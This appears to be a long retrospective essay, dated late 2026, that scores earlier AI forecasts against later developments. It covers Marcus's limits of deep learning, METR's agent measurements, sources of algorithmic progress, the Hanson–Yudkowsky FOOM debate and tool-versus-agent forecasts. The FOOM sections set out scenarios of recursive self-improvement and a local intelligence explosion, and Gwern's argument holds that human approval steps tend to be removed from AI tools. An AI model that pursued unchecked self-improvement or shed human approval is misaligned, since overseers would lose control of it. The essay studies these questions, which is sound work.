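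LeCun's claim that AI would learn mostly through prediction held up, since GPT-3 learned almost everything it knew by predicting text. But he had expected video to be the main source, and text worked first, partly because a network can give a probability to every possible next word, while there are far too many possible next frames to do the same for video. Reinforcement learning on reasoning has also become a bigger part of training than LeCun suggested when he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. He now argues that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, so he would not call their success proof that he was right.

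### Marcus's ten limits in 2026

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning. He qualified nearly all of them with "thus far", so they described the systems of 2018, mostly accurately. They are now a useful test of how far the same basic method could go.

| Limit in 2018 | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Needs huge amounts of data | Learns many tasks from a prompt, but only after training on more text than anyone could read | Reduced |
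| Shallow, with little transfer | One model handles many unrelated tasks, though robots lag behind | Reduced |
| No natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Writes long programs and formal proofs, which consist of parts within parts | Solved |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Draws conclusions that no text states, including new mathematical results | Solved |
| Not transparent | Developers can't explain most of what the parameters do | Persisting |
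| Poorly integrated with prior knowledge | Learns facts from text and documents, but engineers can't reliably correct a single fact inside it | Reduced |
| Can't inherently tell causes from correlations | Works out the rules of new games by acting, but is still a poor research scientist | Reduced |
| Assumes a stable world | Can look up recent events, but its parameters stay fixed between training runs | Reduced |
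| Answers can't be fully trusted | Still makes errors in routine office work | Persisting |
| Difficult to engineer with | Easy to build a demonstration, hard to guarantee how it will behave | Persisting |

Existing methods did best at overcoming limits on what a system could do, and the three limits that remain concern whether anyone can know in advance how it will behave.

The change is clearest in open-ended inference. Marcus argued in 2018 that a system unable to represent the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary" could not work out who was leaving whom. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI after learning that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had worked on for several weeks.

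Marcus pointed out that language models treated sentences as flat sequences of words, although sentences have a hierarchical structure. In "the teenager who previously crossed the Atlantic set a record", for example, one clause sits inside another. He thought this mismatch would keep causing mistakes. Transformers still receive text as a flat sequence, as he described, but they learn to keep track of the nesting anyway, so the design mattered less than he expected.

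His examples of missing common sense have held up worst. He asked whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin, and how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. Of questions like the second, he wrote, "No training set will tell us that." Models did learn to answer such questions from a large enough collection of web pages, partly because people have described so many similar situations.

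The main disagreement about Marcus's 1997 experiment is whether language models have learned to go beyond their training examples, or whether the examples now cover so much that people seldom ask for anything outside them. Both are probably true to some extent. GPT-6 Astra's success at new games is good evidence of the first. The difficulties of home robots fit the second, since there is no collection of examples of handling cloth comparable to the text on the web.

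The evidence on learning from little data is also mixed. Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister aged between 10 and 21 and noted that a person needs only the definition to start using the word. A language model can now do this too, but only after training on an enormous amount of data. The data is therefore needed for initial training rather than for each new task.

Marcus's complaint about trust still stands. He cited an experiment in which adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage cut the average accuracy of 16 question-answering systems from 75% to 36%. Current models handle much harder distractions, but even GPT-6 Astra is not yet dependable at routine business workflows. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) allows that reliability may be improving but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify what investors are spending.

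He also proposed four tests of progress. General models can now pass two of them, answering open-ended questions about a story and reasoning about school science. A third required a system to get better at one game by learning another, and Astra's results don't show whether it does. The last required a robot to put up a tent or assemble IKEA shelves from the instructions. Current robots are still far from doing this, and take minutes to fold a shirt.

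Alongside the list, Marcus wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". This forecast failed badly, since GPT-2 appeared 13 months later and GPT-3 the year after that. His other forecast, that general AI will need other techniques, is still open. Geoffrey Hinton also had doubts, and in 2017 he told the news site Axios that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation, the procedure for adjusting a network's parameters that he had helped to develop. According to Axios, he suggested that researchers would probably have to invent entirely new methods. Developers still train almost every large model with backpropagation.

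### Search, tools and symbolic parts

Marcus believes that events have proved him right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he argued in April 2026 that the most important recent system was Claude Code, the software that lets Anthropic's models edit and run programs, and that it was not pure deep learning. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules, with 486 branching points. Marcus called this combination of neural networks and classical symbolic programs neurosymbolic AI. He wrote that it was the reason Claude Code was better, and that the improvement was not "because of scaling". He put AlphaFold, AlphaProof and tools that let a chatbot run code in the same category.

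He has a good point about several of these. AlphaProof and AxiomProver depended on Lean, a symbolic program, to check their proofs. An agent that writes a short program to add up a column of figures will make fewer mistakes than one that predicts the total.

The evidence about Claude Code itself is much weaker. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these two elaborate products with METR's own general-purpose software. One of METR's programs, ReAct, is a very simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

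Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well with the simple loop as with Claude Code, which suggests that Claude Code's success did not come from its rules. When METR repeatedly resampled the results to see how much depended on chance, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's Codex software beat METR's alternative for GPT-5 in only 14.5%. METR cautions that people normally use these products interactively, while its test lets the model work alone, and that its set-up of the products was still rough.

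The timing also suggests that the models mattered more than the software used with them. METR was already testing Claude Code in April 2025, but *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates the important moment for AI programming to that November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. The new model and the existing software worked together, but the model had changed most.

The simple loop in METR's test also let the models run programs, so the test does not show that symbolic tools are useless. It only compares different software around a model that already has such tools. The remaining disagreement is about who supplies the symbolic part. In 2018 Marcus wanted researchers to build symbolic operations into AI systems, whereas current agents write most of their symbolic programs themselves, as needed.

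Brooker (2025) argues that a model that writes and runs code fits Sutton's lesson. Sutton objected to building "how we think we think" into AI systems, and a model that runs code is using a more efficient kind of computation. Sutton also named search as one of his two general methods, so a system that searches for proofs fits the lesson too.

How well Marcus's prediction has held up depends on what counts as a hybrid. One reader supported him by recalling that OpenAI had used simple text matching to catch bad outputs from GPT-3. That standard would make almost every AI product a neurosymbolic hybrid, so the prediction could hardly have failed. The prediction has not come true if designers must give the reasoning part of the system explicit rules and variables. An intermediate claim, that networks reason more reliably when they can use symbolic tools, has held up.

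Designed hybrids can still help on narrow problems. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program with no neural network that solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. It reached 32% when combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, but this was still far below the 2026 winner's score. Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, praises another hybrid that used almost a hundred times less energy than language models, but concedes that its developers built it for one purpose.

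### Games before text

Supporters of general AI also misjudged how it would develop. Before 2019 OpenAI and DeepMind put much of their effort into games and simulated worlds, where a program can practise endlessly and the score shows whether it is improving. In 2016 OpenAI announced that it wanted to solve a wide variety of games with a single agent. Later that year it released Universe, a collection of games and other software in which it hoped to train such an agent. DeepMind moved from Atari games to Go and then to the strategy game StarCraft II.

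According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"*, the training run that used the most computation in 2019 was for DeepMind's AlphaStar, which could only play StarCraft. The run took about 10²³ calculations. The following year, OpenAI used roughly three times as many to train GPT-3, a general-purpose model.

A program trained on a game mostly learns to play that game, whereas a network that learns to predict text has to pick up something about many subjects, because text touches on nearly everything people do. In 2018, Marcus pointed out that DeepMind's Atari system learned each game separately, and that a similar program failed at Breakout when researchers moved the paddle slightly. But he did not think that text prediction would do better.

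OpenAI's 2016 goals also included building an agent that understood language, and a small group there trained a network to predict product reviews in 2017 and the first GPT model in 2018. OpenAI later used the reinforcement learning algorithm from its work on the video game Dota 2 to make GPT-3 follow instructions. The company was right in 2015 that researchers would gradually reduce the limits of narrow systems, but for several years it worked hardest on the wrong limits.

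### How much of the progress was scale

Researchers compare new techniques with scale by converting both into computing power. A technique with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 lets a developer match the old performance with a tenth of the computation. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that better algorithms contributed roughly half as much as additional computing power. On that estimate, scale accounts for about two-thirds of the combined gain.

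In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of algorithmic gains in efficiency. Earlier work had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the modern refinements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most refinements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

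Another comparison was between transformers and LSTMs, the older type of network that developers had used for text. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Because the transformer's advantage grew with scale, some of the progress that seemed to come from a stream of new inventions came from using one invention on bigger computers.

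Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360 times by 2023. Two changes made up most of it:

- replacing LSTMs with transformers: 352 times
- the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used: 3.7 times

Together, the two changes give a gain of about 1,300-fold, out of a total of 3,360-fold. Gains that multiply have to be compared on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 88% of the total (log 1,300 / log 3,360 = 0.88).

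Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017. It already existed when Marcus wrote, seven months later, that deep learning might be approaching a wall, but not when Christiano and Lake and colleagues wrote in 2016. The transformer was the most valuable new technique of the five years after Marcus wrote, but it was a better design for a neural network, trained in the usual way, and not a new theory of intelligence.

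The figures are less certain than they look. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimates for 2023 extend the results to about 100,000 times more computation than any test used. The estimates also leave out most improvements in data and everything developers do after the first stage of training.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. Scale can't explain all of this progress, because OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both took about the same amount of computation to train.

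The author doubts that new algorithms explain most of this efficiency gain. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet their designs are not very different. Better data is a more likely explanation. Developers now filter their text carefully, have models write training material, and pay for tasks on which a model can train by reinforcement learning. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. Neither side of the old dispute gave this kind of work much attention, since it involves neither larger networks nor new ideas about intelligence.

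There is no good estimate for the later stages of training, because companies publish little about them. These stages matter, since reinforcement learning on reasoning helped o3 score much higher on the first version of ARC than larger models alone had. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, and o3 was still a neural network that predicted the next token, so this counts as extending existing methods in the sense OpenAI meant in 2015. But a forecaster who expected scaling alone to be enough would have been wrong about o3.

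## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, 2008 to 2013

From 2008 to 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about whether AI would advance through new ideas or more computing power. They also disagreed about whether one project would get far ahead of the rest of the world. Hanson came closer to predicting how developers would build AI, while Yudkowsky came closer to predicting how much a single system would be able to do.

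Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate in late 2008 on a blog they shared, and debated again in person in 2011. MIRI, where Yudkowsky worked, published the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate and some later writing as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The book has more than 700 pages, and hardly any of its predictions come with a date or a probability.

### One explosive project or a growing economy

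Yudkowsky predicted that AI would at some point make a sudden, local jump in ability, over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (page 235). Both men called this "foom". He pictured a small team in a basement using a few deep insights to build an AI that could reprogram itself (page 436).

His argument was about feedback. When people improve computers, the brains doing the research stay the same. When an AI improves itself, each gain also makes it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to investing in a bond (page 259):

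- spending the returns: y = m × t
- reinvesting the returns: dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(mt)

Here y is the total return, t is time and m is the rate. Spending the returns gives linear growth, and reinvesting them gives exponential growth. Technology was already growing roughly exponentially with human researchers, so Yudkowsky expected it to grow even faster once computers did the research.

Self-improvement could also fizzle out, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a chain reaction in uranium. If each improvement makes an average of 0.9 further improvements possible, one improvement leads to about ten in total, and then progress stops. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements (1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117), and the rounds keep growing. He thought an AI was unlikely to land in the narrow range between these outcomes where people could keep pace with it.

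Hanson replied that anyone can build a model that shows explosive growth by including two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else (pages 354 to 355). In a real economy, he argued, dozens of factors change together, with several such feedback loops among them, and the result is usually steady exponential growth. His main example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team had built the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing by 1968 and used its own tools to make better ones. If feedback and a few insights were enough, Engelbart's team should have moved far ahead of everyone else. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users (page 10).

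Hanson therefore expected many AI systems to improve together by sharing parts and knowledge. Even so, he thought the world economy might start growing a hundred to a thousand times faster within the next century, after a transition of several years.

### Replacing a person in just one job

Most of the debate was about speed, but pages 275 to 277 address whether AI would stay narrow. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to be forecasting a large population of AIs, each with human-level ability and common sense only in the field its makers had built it for. The population as a whole might outdo any person, though no single AI would. Yudkowsky warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson, then explained why he did not expect that outcome.

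He wrote that Deep Blue could win at chess in its own inhuman way, but that a job such as biology research requires people to connect different fields, form new hypotheses and plan far ahead. He doubted that anyone could "replace a human in just that one job" without building a system "able to learn many different jobs". He compared a human-level AI limited to one such job to a world economy that could manufacture toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs.

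In 2023 a pseudonymous forum writer, 1a3orn, scored the book's predictions in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* and found too little evidence to judge this one, because no AI could yet plan over long periods. There is more evidence now. The systems that can do most of a programmer's work are general models that can also answer legal questions and solve research problems in mathematics. AlphaFold does one task in biology extremely well, but like Deep Blue it is specialised, and it cannot do the rest of a biologist's work.

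Yudkowsky's claim about breadth has held up, though current agents are still too unreliable to replace most researchers or office workers outright. The best counterexample is driverless taxis, where a specialised system does a driver's job in several cities, but driving requires little of the hypothesis-forming he had in mind.

Hanson's statements on breadth have fared worse. On page 341 he called it "pure fantasy" that people could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Developers have since made much progress towards this by feeding web text into transformers, though people still dispute whether the result is human-level intelligence. On the next page he wrote that an AI would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". That describes language models well, but they inherit this content by training on web text, the kind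 of method he had doubted.

In September 2019, more than six months after GPT-2 came out, Hanson still held that the key to intelligence was having many tools that were not fully general, and that most of the value lay in the more specific ones. He said this in an interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. GPT-3 appeared the following year and would have surprised someone who held this view far more than someone who believed the toaster argument.

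Yudkowsky has claimed more credit than this, later telling the AI researcher Richard Ngo that Hanson "did not think something like GPT-3 should exist". He remembered arguing in the debate that people can design cars even though the brain has no special region for it, so a single architecture can handle many fields. He said GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued. 1a3orn searched the book of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument.

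The toaster passage is about how many jobs a human-level AI could learn, and makes no prediction about how simple its design would be. Yudkowsky also said that human-level AI was perhaps ten insights away (page 445), but needing few insights doesn't necessarily make a design simple. As 1a3orn points out, steering a rocket also depends on only a few insights, and rockets are complicated. The claim that simple designs would generalise is therefore too vague to score. One reader still took Yudkowsky's side, arguing that if Hanson were right, deep learning should hardly have worked at all, because each skill would have needed its own engineering.

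### Cyc and brain emulation

Yudkowsky was most clearly right about Cyc, the enormous store of hand-entered facts. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built Eurisko, a program that could improve its own methods, and concluded from it that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and wanted people to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself (page 226).

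On page 228, Yudkowsky proposed testing an AI program by replacing every English word in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, but he thought Cyc would lose nearly all its abilities, because it only linked words to other words. Hanson objected that a person whose words were scrambled would also be unable to hold a conversation.

Hanson had a point, since a language model would also fail the test if someone scrambled its vocabulary after training. But Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson had written that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would probably import Cyc's knowledge (page 227). By 2011 he accepted that Lenat might have collected the wrong content or used the wrong format (page 497). The leading language models learned their facts from ordinary text instead of Cyc. Lenat was right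 that a capable AI has to know a great deal, but wrong about how it would acquire that knowledge.

Yudkowsky also did better on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running the copy on a computer. Hanson thought emulation was slightly more likely than not to arrive before human-level AI built in other ways (page 26), and Yudkowsky thought it less likely. Nobody is close to emulating a human brain, while AI has advanced a great deal. This is weak evidence because neither man was confident. If Hanson had given AI a 45% chance of coming first and Yudkowsky had given it 80%, AI coming first would favour Yudkowsky by less than two to one.

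### Sharing between AI systems

Hanson did better on whether AI systems would be able to share what they learned. This was important to the main dispute, because one project can hardly get far ahead of the others if its gains spread quickly.

Yudkowsky expected that AIs would find it difficult to share what they had learned. He wrote that even two AIs with the same program would form their own concepts after seeing the same apple, and their thoughts would in effect be in different languages (page 278). He pointed out that AI developers in 2008 could sometimes get ready-made data but never bought ready-made learned content. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many forms and then converge (page 339). He gave steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail as examples of forms that lost.

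1a3orn judged that Hanson had predicted this better than Yudkowsky. By then, most developers had settled on neural networks, and increasingly on transformers. They regularly reused parts of trained networks in new systems, and could merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their parameters. Reuse has become more common since then. For example, developers now make medical models from general ones.

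Some readers disputed the verdict. One said that companies mostly train each new model from scratch, as Yudkowsky's view would suggest. Others pointed out that averaging two networks' parameters works only if both began from the same partly trained version, so it can't combine language models that two companies trained separately.

That supports Yudkowsky's point about the inside of a network, but the barrier has mattered less than he expected. Developers can train one model on examples written by another, as hobbyists were already doing with GPT-4's output in 2023. Yudkowsky had thought it would take "an immense amount of work" to create a language in which different AIs could exchange facts (page 279), but ordinary English turned out to be good enough.

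Yudkowsky also predicted that improvements to one AI system would mostly not carry over to others (pages 280 to 281). The transformer is strong evidence against this, since Google researchers designed it for translation and developers now use it for text, images and proteins. 1a3orn judged Hanson's position on this question entirely correct.

One reader fairly objected that this misread Yudkowsky, who had been writing about changes an AI makes to its own program, not methods that researchers publish. His firmest statement also assumed that AI projects would keep using incompatible designs, but they did not. Although companies have become more secretive since 2023, rivals still catch up quickly. For example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the same gold-medal score at the mathematics Olympiad in the same year. Hanson's view of how improvements spread has held up better so far, though nobody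 has yet tested the case Yudkowsky cared about most.

### Computing power and deep insights

Yudkowsky's worst prediction was about hardware. On page 257 he guessed that a mind roughly as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996. He thought evolution had produced a badly designed brain, which must be very inefficient because its neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second. He called the guess a rough estimate with "no real numbers behind it".

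In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to "implement old methods more vigorously" (page 497), and Sutton made a similar argument eight years later. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. A good desktop from 2008, which could do perhaps 5 × 10¹⁰ a second, would have needed about 190,000 years to complete them.

Yudkowsky has since attributed the huge use of computing power to the limits of researchers, not to any basic fact about computer science. He may be right that a far more efficient method exists. But a forecast of how AI will develop has to account for the limits of the people developing it, so his view still failed as a forecast.

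A reader defended him by distinguishing training from use, since a trained language model can run on a laptop. 1a3orn replied that the models small enough for a laptop were much less capable than the best ones and could not keep learning. Small models have since improved a lot, but even gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a good laptop, took about as much computation to train as GPT-3.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about neural networks. On pages 346 to 347 he listed five ways that people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the best available neural networks on it. Others were to enter huge numbers of common-sense facts, copy the brain from detailed scans, and evolve an AI by simulated natural selection. He granted that scanning and evolution would work eventually, given enough resources, but did not say the same of the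 supercomputer approach, which was the closest of the five to what OpenAI later did.

The disagreement about insights is harder to judge. Yudkowsky expected a handful of important ones, while Hanson expected many small ones and a few large ones (page 144). 1a3orn leaned towards Hanson, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways. A reader objected that greater scale and one or two simple ideas explained most of the progress between models.

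Later measurements by Gundlach and colleagues partly support both sides. The transformer and one other change accounted for most of the efficiency gain they could explain, but data has probably improved through a great many small changes. Hanson's mixture of small and large insights fits this pattern at least as well as Yudkowsky's handful of insights.

### Human knowledge and AlphaGo Zero

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much an AI would need from human civilisation. Hanson argued that if a group of people had better brains but were alone in a forest, everyone else would still outcompete them by using humanity's accumulated knowledge (page 449). Yudkowsky thought the right design mattered much more. He pointed out that chimpanzees have brains quite similar to ours, yet no amount of accumulated knowledge would let them do science (page 448).

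In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without any human games. It played against itself, almost at random at first. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who was winning, and a search used both to look ahead and choose better moves. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's choices and predict who would win, and repeated the process. After three days, the program was far stronger than any person.

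Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, treated AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that the program played better without centuries of human Go knowledge, and that a single laboratory had built it without relying on a market in AI components. Go programs had also gone from posing no threat to professionals to far surpassing them in about two years, even though the programs were not redesigning themselves. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because "reality held a more extreme position than I did". He also acknowledged that AlphaGo was not a general AI.

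Hanson replied that people had long had simple tools that do one thing better than any human, such as programs that sort lists, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He thought a system with abilities as broad as the world economy's would need complicated combinations of many such tools, which might take centuries to develop at past rates of progress. He suggested looking at how complex broad AI systems turned out to be once they existed.

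Language models can support either side on that test. GPT-3's design is simple, with one kind of layer repeated many times, which counts against Hanson. But its parameters contain a great deal of detail learned from human writing, the kind of content he had always said would matter. His estimate of centuries could still prove right, but it looks far less likely than it did in 2017.

1a3orn thought the question of human content was too unclear to decide for either man, but saw more evidence for Hanson in general systems than in games. GPT-4 learned from a large share of everything people have written. Google's PaLM 2 paper credited 18 people for work on data, more than for the model's design. Even among game programs, DeepMind's StarCraft program needed human games to get started.

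Training on reasoning has since slightly strengthened the evidence for Yudkowsky's view. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by trying problems with checkable answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, but it started from a network already trained on a vast amount of human text. Hanson has therefore been more accurate about general systems so far, although Yudkowsky was right about games with fixed rules.

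### Garfinkel's criticism of Yudkowsky's record

By 2022 Yudkowsky was saying AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's record did not justify giving his estimates special weight. Two early forecasts had failed. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would arrive by 2010. In 2001 his institute predicted that its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

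Garfinkel also found Yudkowsky's case for foom weak. Yudkowsky had argued, among other things, that a human genome takes up less than a gigabyte, so the recipe for a mind must be short (page 444). Garfinkel replied that even if a fairly short program could produce a mind, computing power might still be the main obstacle to building one. He also mentioned an exchange on page 400 in which Hanson asked about the economy growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this didn't sound right except at the very end, after the AI had nanotechnology, and that reaching the critical point might take some years. Garfinkel thought even a reduced version of this scenario was extreme.

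Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked bad predictions, and also noted Hanson's mistake about Cyc. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that he had long since disowned what he wrote before 2002, and that he had called the 2001 forecast "only a guess". One commenter argued that a mixed record is to be expected when working on a new subject, since people who make no bold claims have nothing to be wrong about. That is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments, but it does not make his probabilities more reliable. Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his conclusion about how far to trust Yudkowsky, but he still saw a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

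### How the weights decide the winner

In 2023, 1a3orn judged Hanson slightly ahead overall. 1a3orn thought a reader who gave Cyc a great deal of weight might call it a draw, but considered the prediction about computing power slightly more important.

| Prediction by Yudkowsky | Pages | 1a3orn in 2023 | Who is ahead in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc will not lead to AI | 225–230 | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
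| AI will come before brain emulation | 26 | Yudkowsky, slightly | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| AIs will struggle to exchange learned content | 278–280, 339–341 | Hanson | Hanson, though less clearly |
| Improvements will stay within one project | 280–281 | Hanson | Hanson |
| Algorithms will matter more than computing power | 257, 497 | Hanson | Hanson |
| Human-made content will matter little | 448–449 | Unclear | Hanson, for general systems |
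| A few deep insights will be enough | 144, 445 | Leaning towards Hanson | Unclear |
| Simple designs will generalise | None found | Probably not a prediction he made | Too vague to score |
| Replacing a person in one job will take a general system | 277 | Too early | Yudkowsky |
| AI will suddenly "foom" | 235 | Not scored | Still open |

If every settled prediction counts equally, Hanson wins four to three, but the two predictions about sharing overlap so much that they could count as one, which would make it three all. The prediction on page 277 matters most to the question of whether AI would stay narrow, and Yudkowsky was right about it. Someone deciding in 2008 how to build a powerful AI would have done better to follow Hanson's views on computing power, provided they ignored his advice about Cyc.

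Nobody can yet score the debate's biggest prediction, Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion. So far AI has developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies improving similar systems over many years. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes AI as getting a bit more useful every month, but an update notes that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. Steady progress so far does not refute Yudkowsky, because he expected the explosion only once AI could do AI research well enough (page 268).

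Neither man has given up his side of the argument. Yudkowsky has said that his views matched what happened better than Hanson's did, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hanson has debated the dangers of AI with a podcast host who wanted to produce the authoritative follow-up to the 2008 exchange. In *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, the host recalls practising Hanson's side of the argument to prepare, but still failing to anticipate all his answers.

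## Forecasts of many specialised services

Hanson thought the key to intelligence was having many tools. Before 2020, several writers similarly expected people to use AI mainly as a large collection of bounded tools or services, not as general agents. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed this idea in the most detail. He was right about much of how companies would develop AI, but he did not expect one model to provide so many of the services. The pseudonymous writer Gwern took the opposing view and made the forecast about AI's form that has held up best, arguing in 2016 that people would turn their tools into agents.

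### Karnofsky's tools and Gwern's agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, for assuming that a general AI would have to be an agent. His model of a safer kind of AI was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument, in which a tool works in two steps:

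1. Calculate which action would best achieve a given aim, using the data available.
2. Describe that action and its likely results to a person.

Like a tool, an agent works out which action would best meet a goal, but it then carries out that action. Karnofsky pointed out that programmers could separate these two steps in nearly all existing software, so they could leave out the second. He thought a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", though he was less confident that the two steps can always be separated in an intelligent system.

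Some readers disagreed at the time. One listed driverless cars, trading algorithms and autopilots, and concluded that "Tools won't remain mere tools for long". Another noted that people already used both search engines and robot vacuum cleaners. This reader inferred that anyone who could build a general tool could also build a general agent, and that demand for agents would not fall. Karnofsky had already accepted that somebody might release an agent to gain power over rivals, but thought that doing so would mean ignoring conventional wisdom about safety.

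Gwern developed the readers' objection into a much fuller argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The commercial half of it relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about speeding up one part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the time the improved part takes, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a trading firm has a person approve every trade, and the approval takes half the total time. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the firm's speed. The better the program gets, the more the firm gains by removing the person.

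Gwern's best example was chess in which people play with the help of programs. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By about 2007 players were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern also thought customers wanted results more than advice. For example, someone who asks for directions would usually rather be driven there.

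Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to consult outside software or the internet. It can also choose only to answer, so with enough training it should never do worse than a tool. Gwern acknowledged that regulation or fear of disasters might slow or stop the spread of agents.

For about two years after ChatGPT came out, Karnofsky's picture better described what most people used. The model wrote an answer and a person decided what to do with it. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser, and a month later Anthropic released Claude Code. That July OpenAI combined Operator and a research agent into one product, ChatGPT agent. By September 2026 OpenAI was selling one model, GPT-6 Astra, for all of this work.

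Gwern's commercial argument has therefore held up. These products would have surprised someone who saw tools as the default far more than someone who agreed with Gwern or with Karnofsky's critics. Gwern's claim about intelligence has partly held up. Language models gained most of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, which involves no agency. But reasoning models do better when they have longer to work on hard problems, and agents do better when they can run programs and look things up. The current version of the essay calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn control. That fits how developers now train agents, though Gwern has revised the essay since GPT-3 and may have added the line with hindsight.

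Karnofsky's forecast partly held up too. His two steps are separable in current agents, because the software that carries out a model's commands can run each one immediately or wait for the user's approval. He was wrong to expect that this separation would keep tools the normal form. He also expected a tool to give people a transparent view of its reasoning, but developers still can't explain most of what happens inside a large model. He had once suspected that the difference between tools and agents explained why AI experts were not worried about the risks, but by 2016 he had dropped that idea after getting to know the field better.

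### Kelly's many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay that intelligence has no single scale. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly thought that engineers, like evolution, have to trade one ability against another, so no machine could be the best at everything. He expected hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind, none of them general-purpose.

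The last part of that forecast failed. General-purpose models appeared within a few years, and they now outperform many systems designed for one task. But Kelly was right that ability is uneven. The same generation of AI can win medals in mathematics but has trouble folding a towel, which would make little sense if intelligence were one quantity. His argument about trade-offs still applies to cost, which is why nobody uses a language model as a chess engine. It implies that a specialised system will often be cheaper for a given task, but not that a general one will be bad at it.

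### How Drexler's services would work

Drexler wrote the documents that became *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) between December 2016 and November 2018, and published them together a month before OpenAI announced GPT-2. He argued against a common picture of superintelligence as a single agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites its own program.

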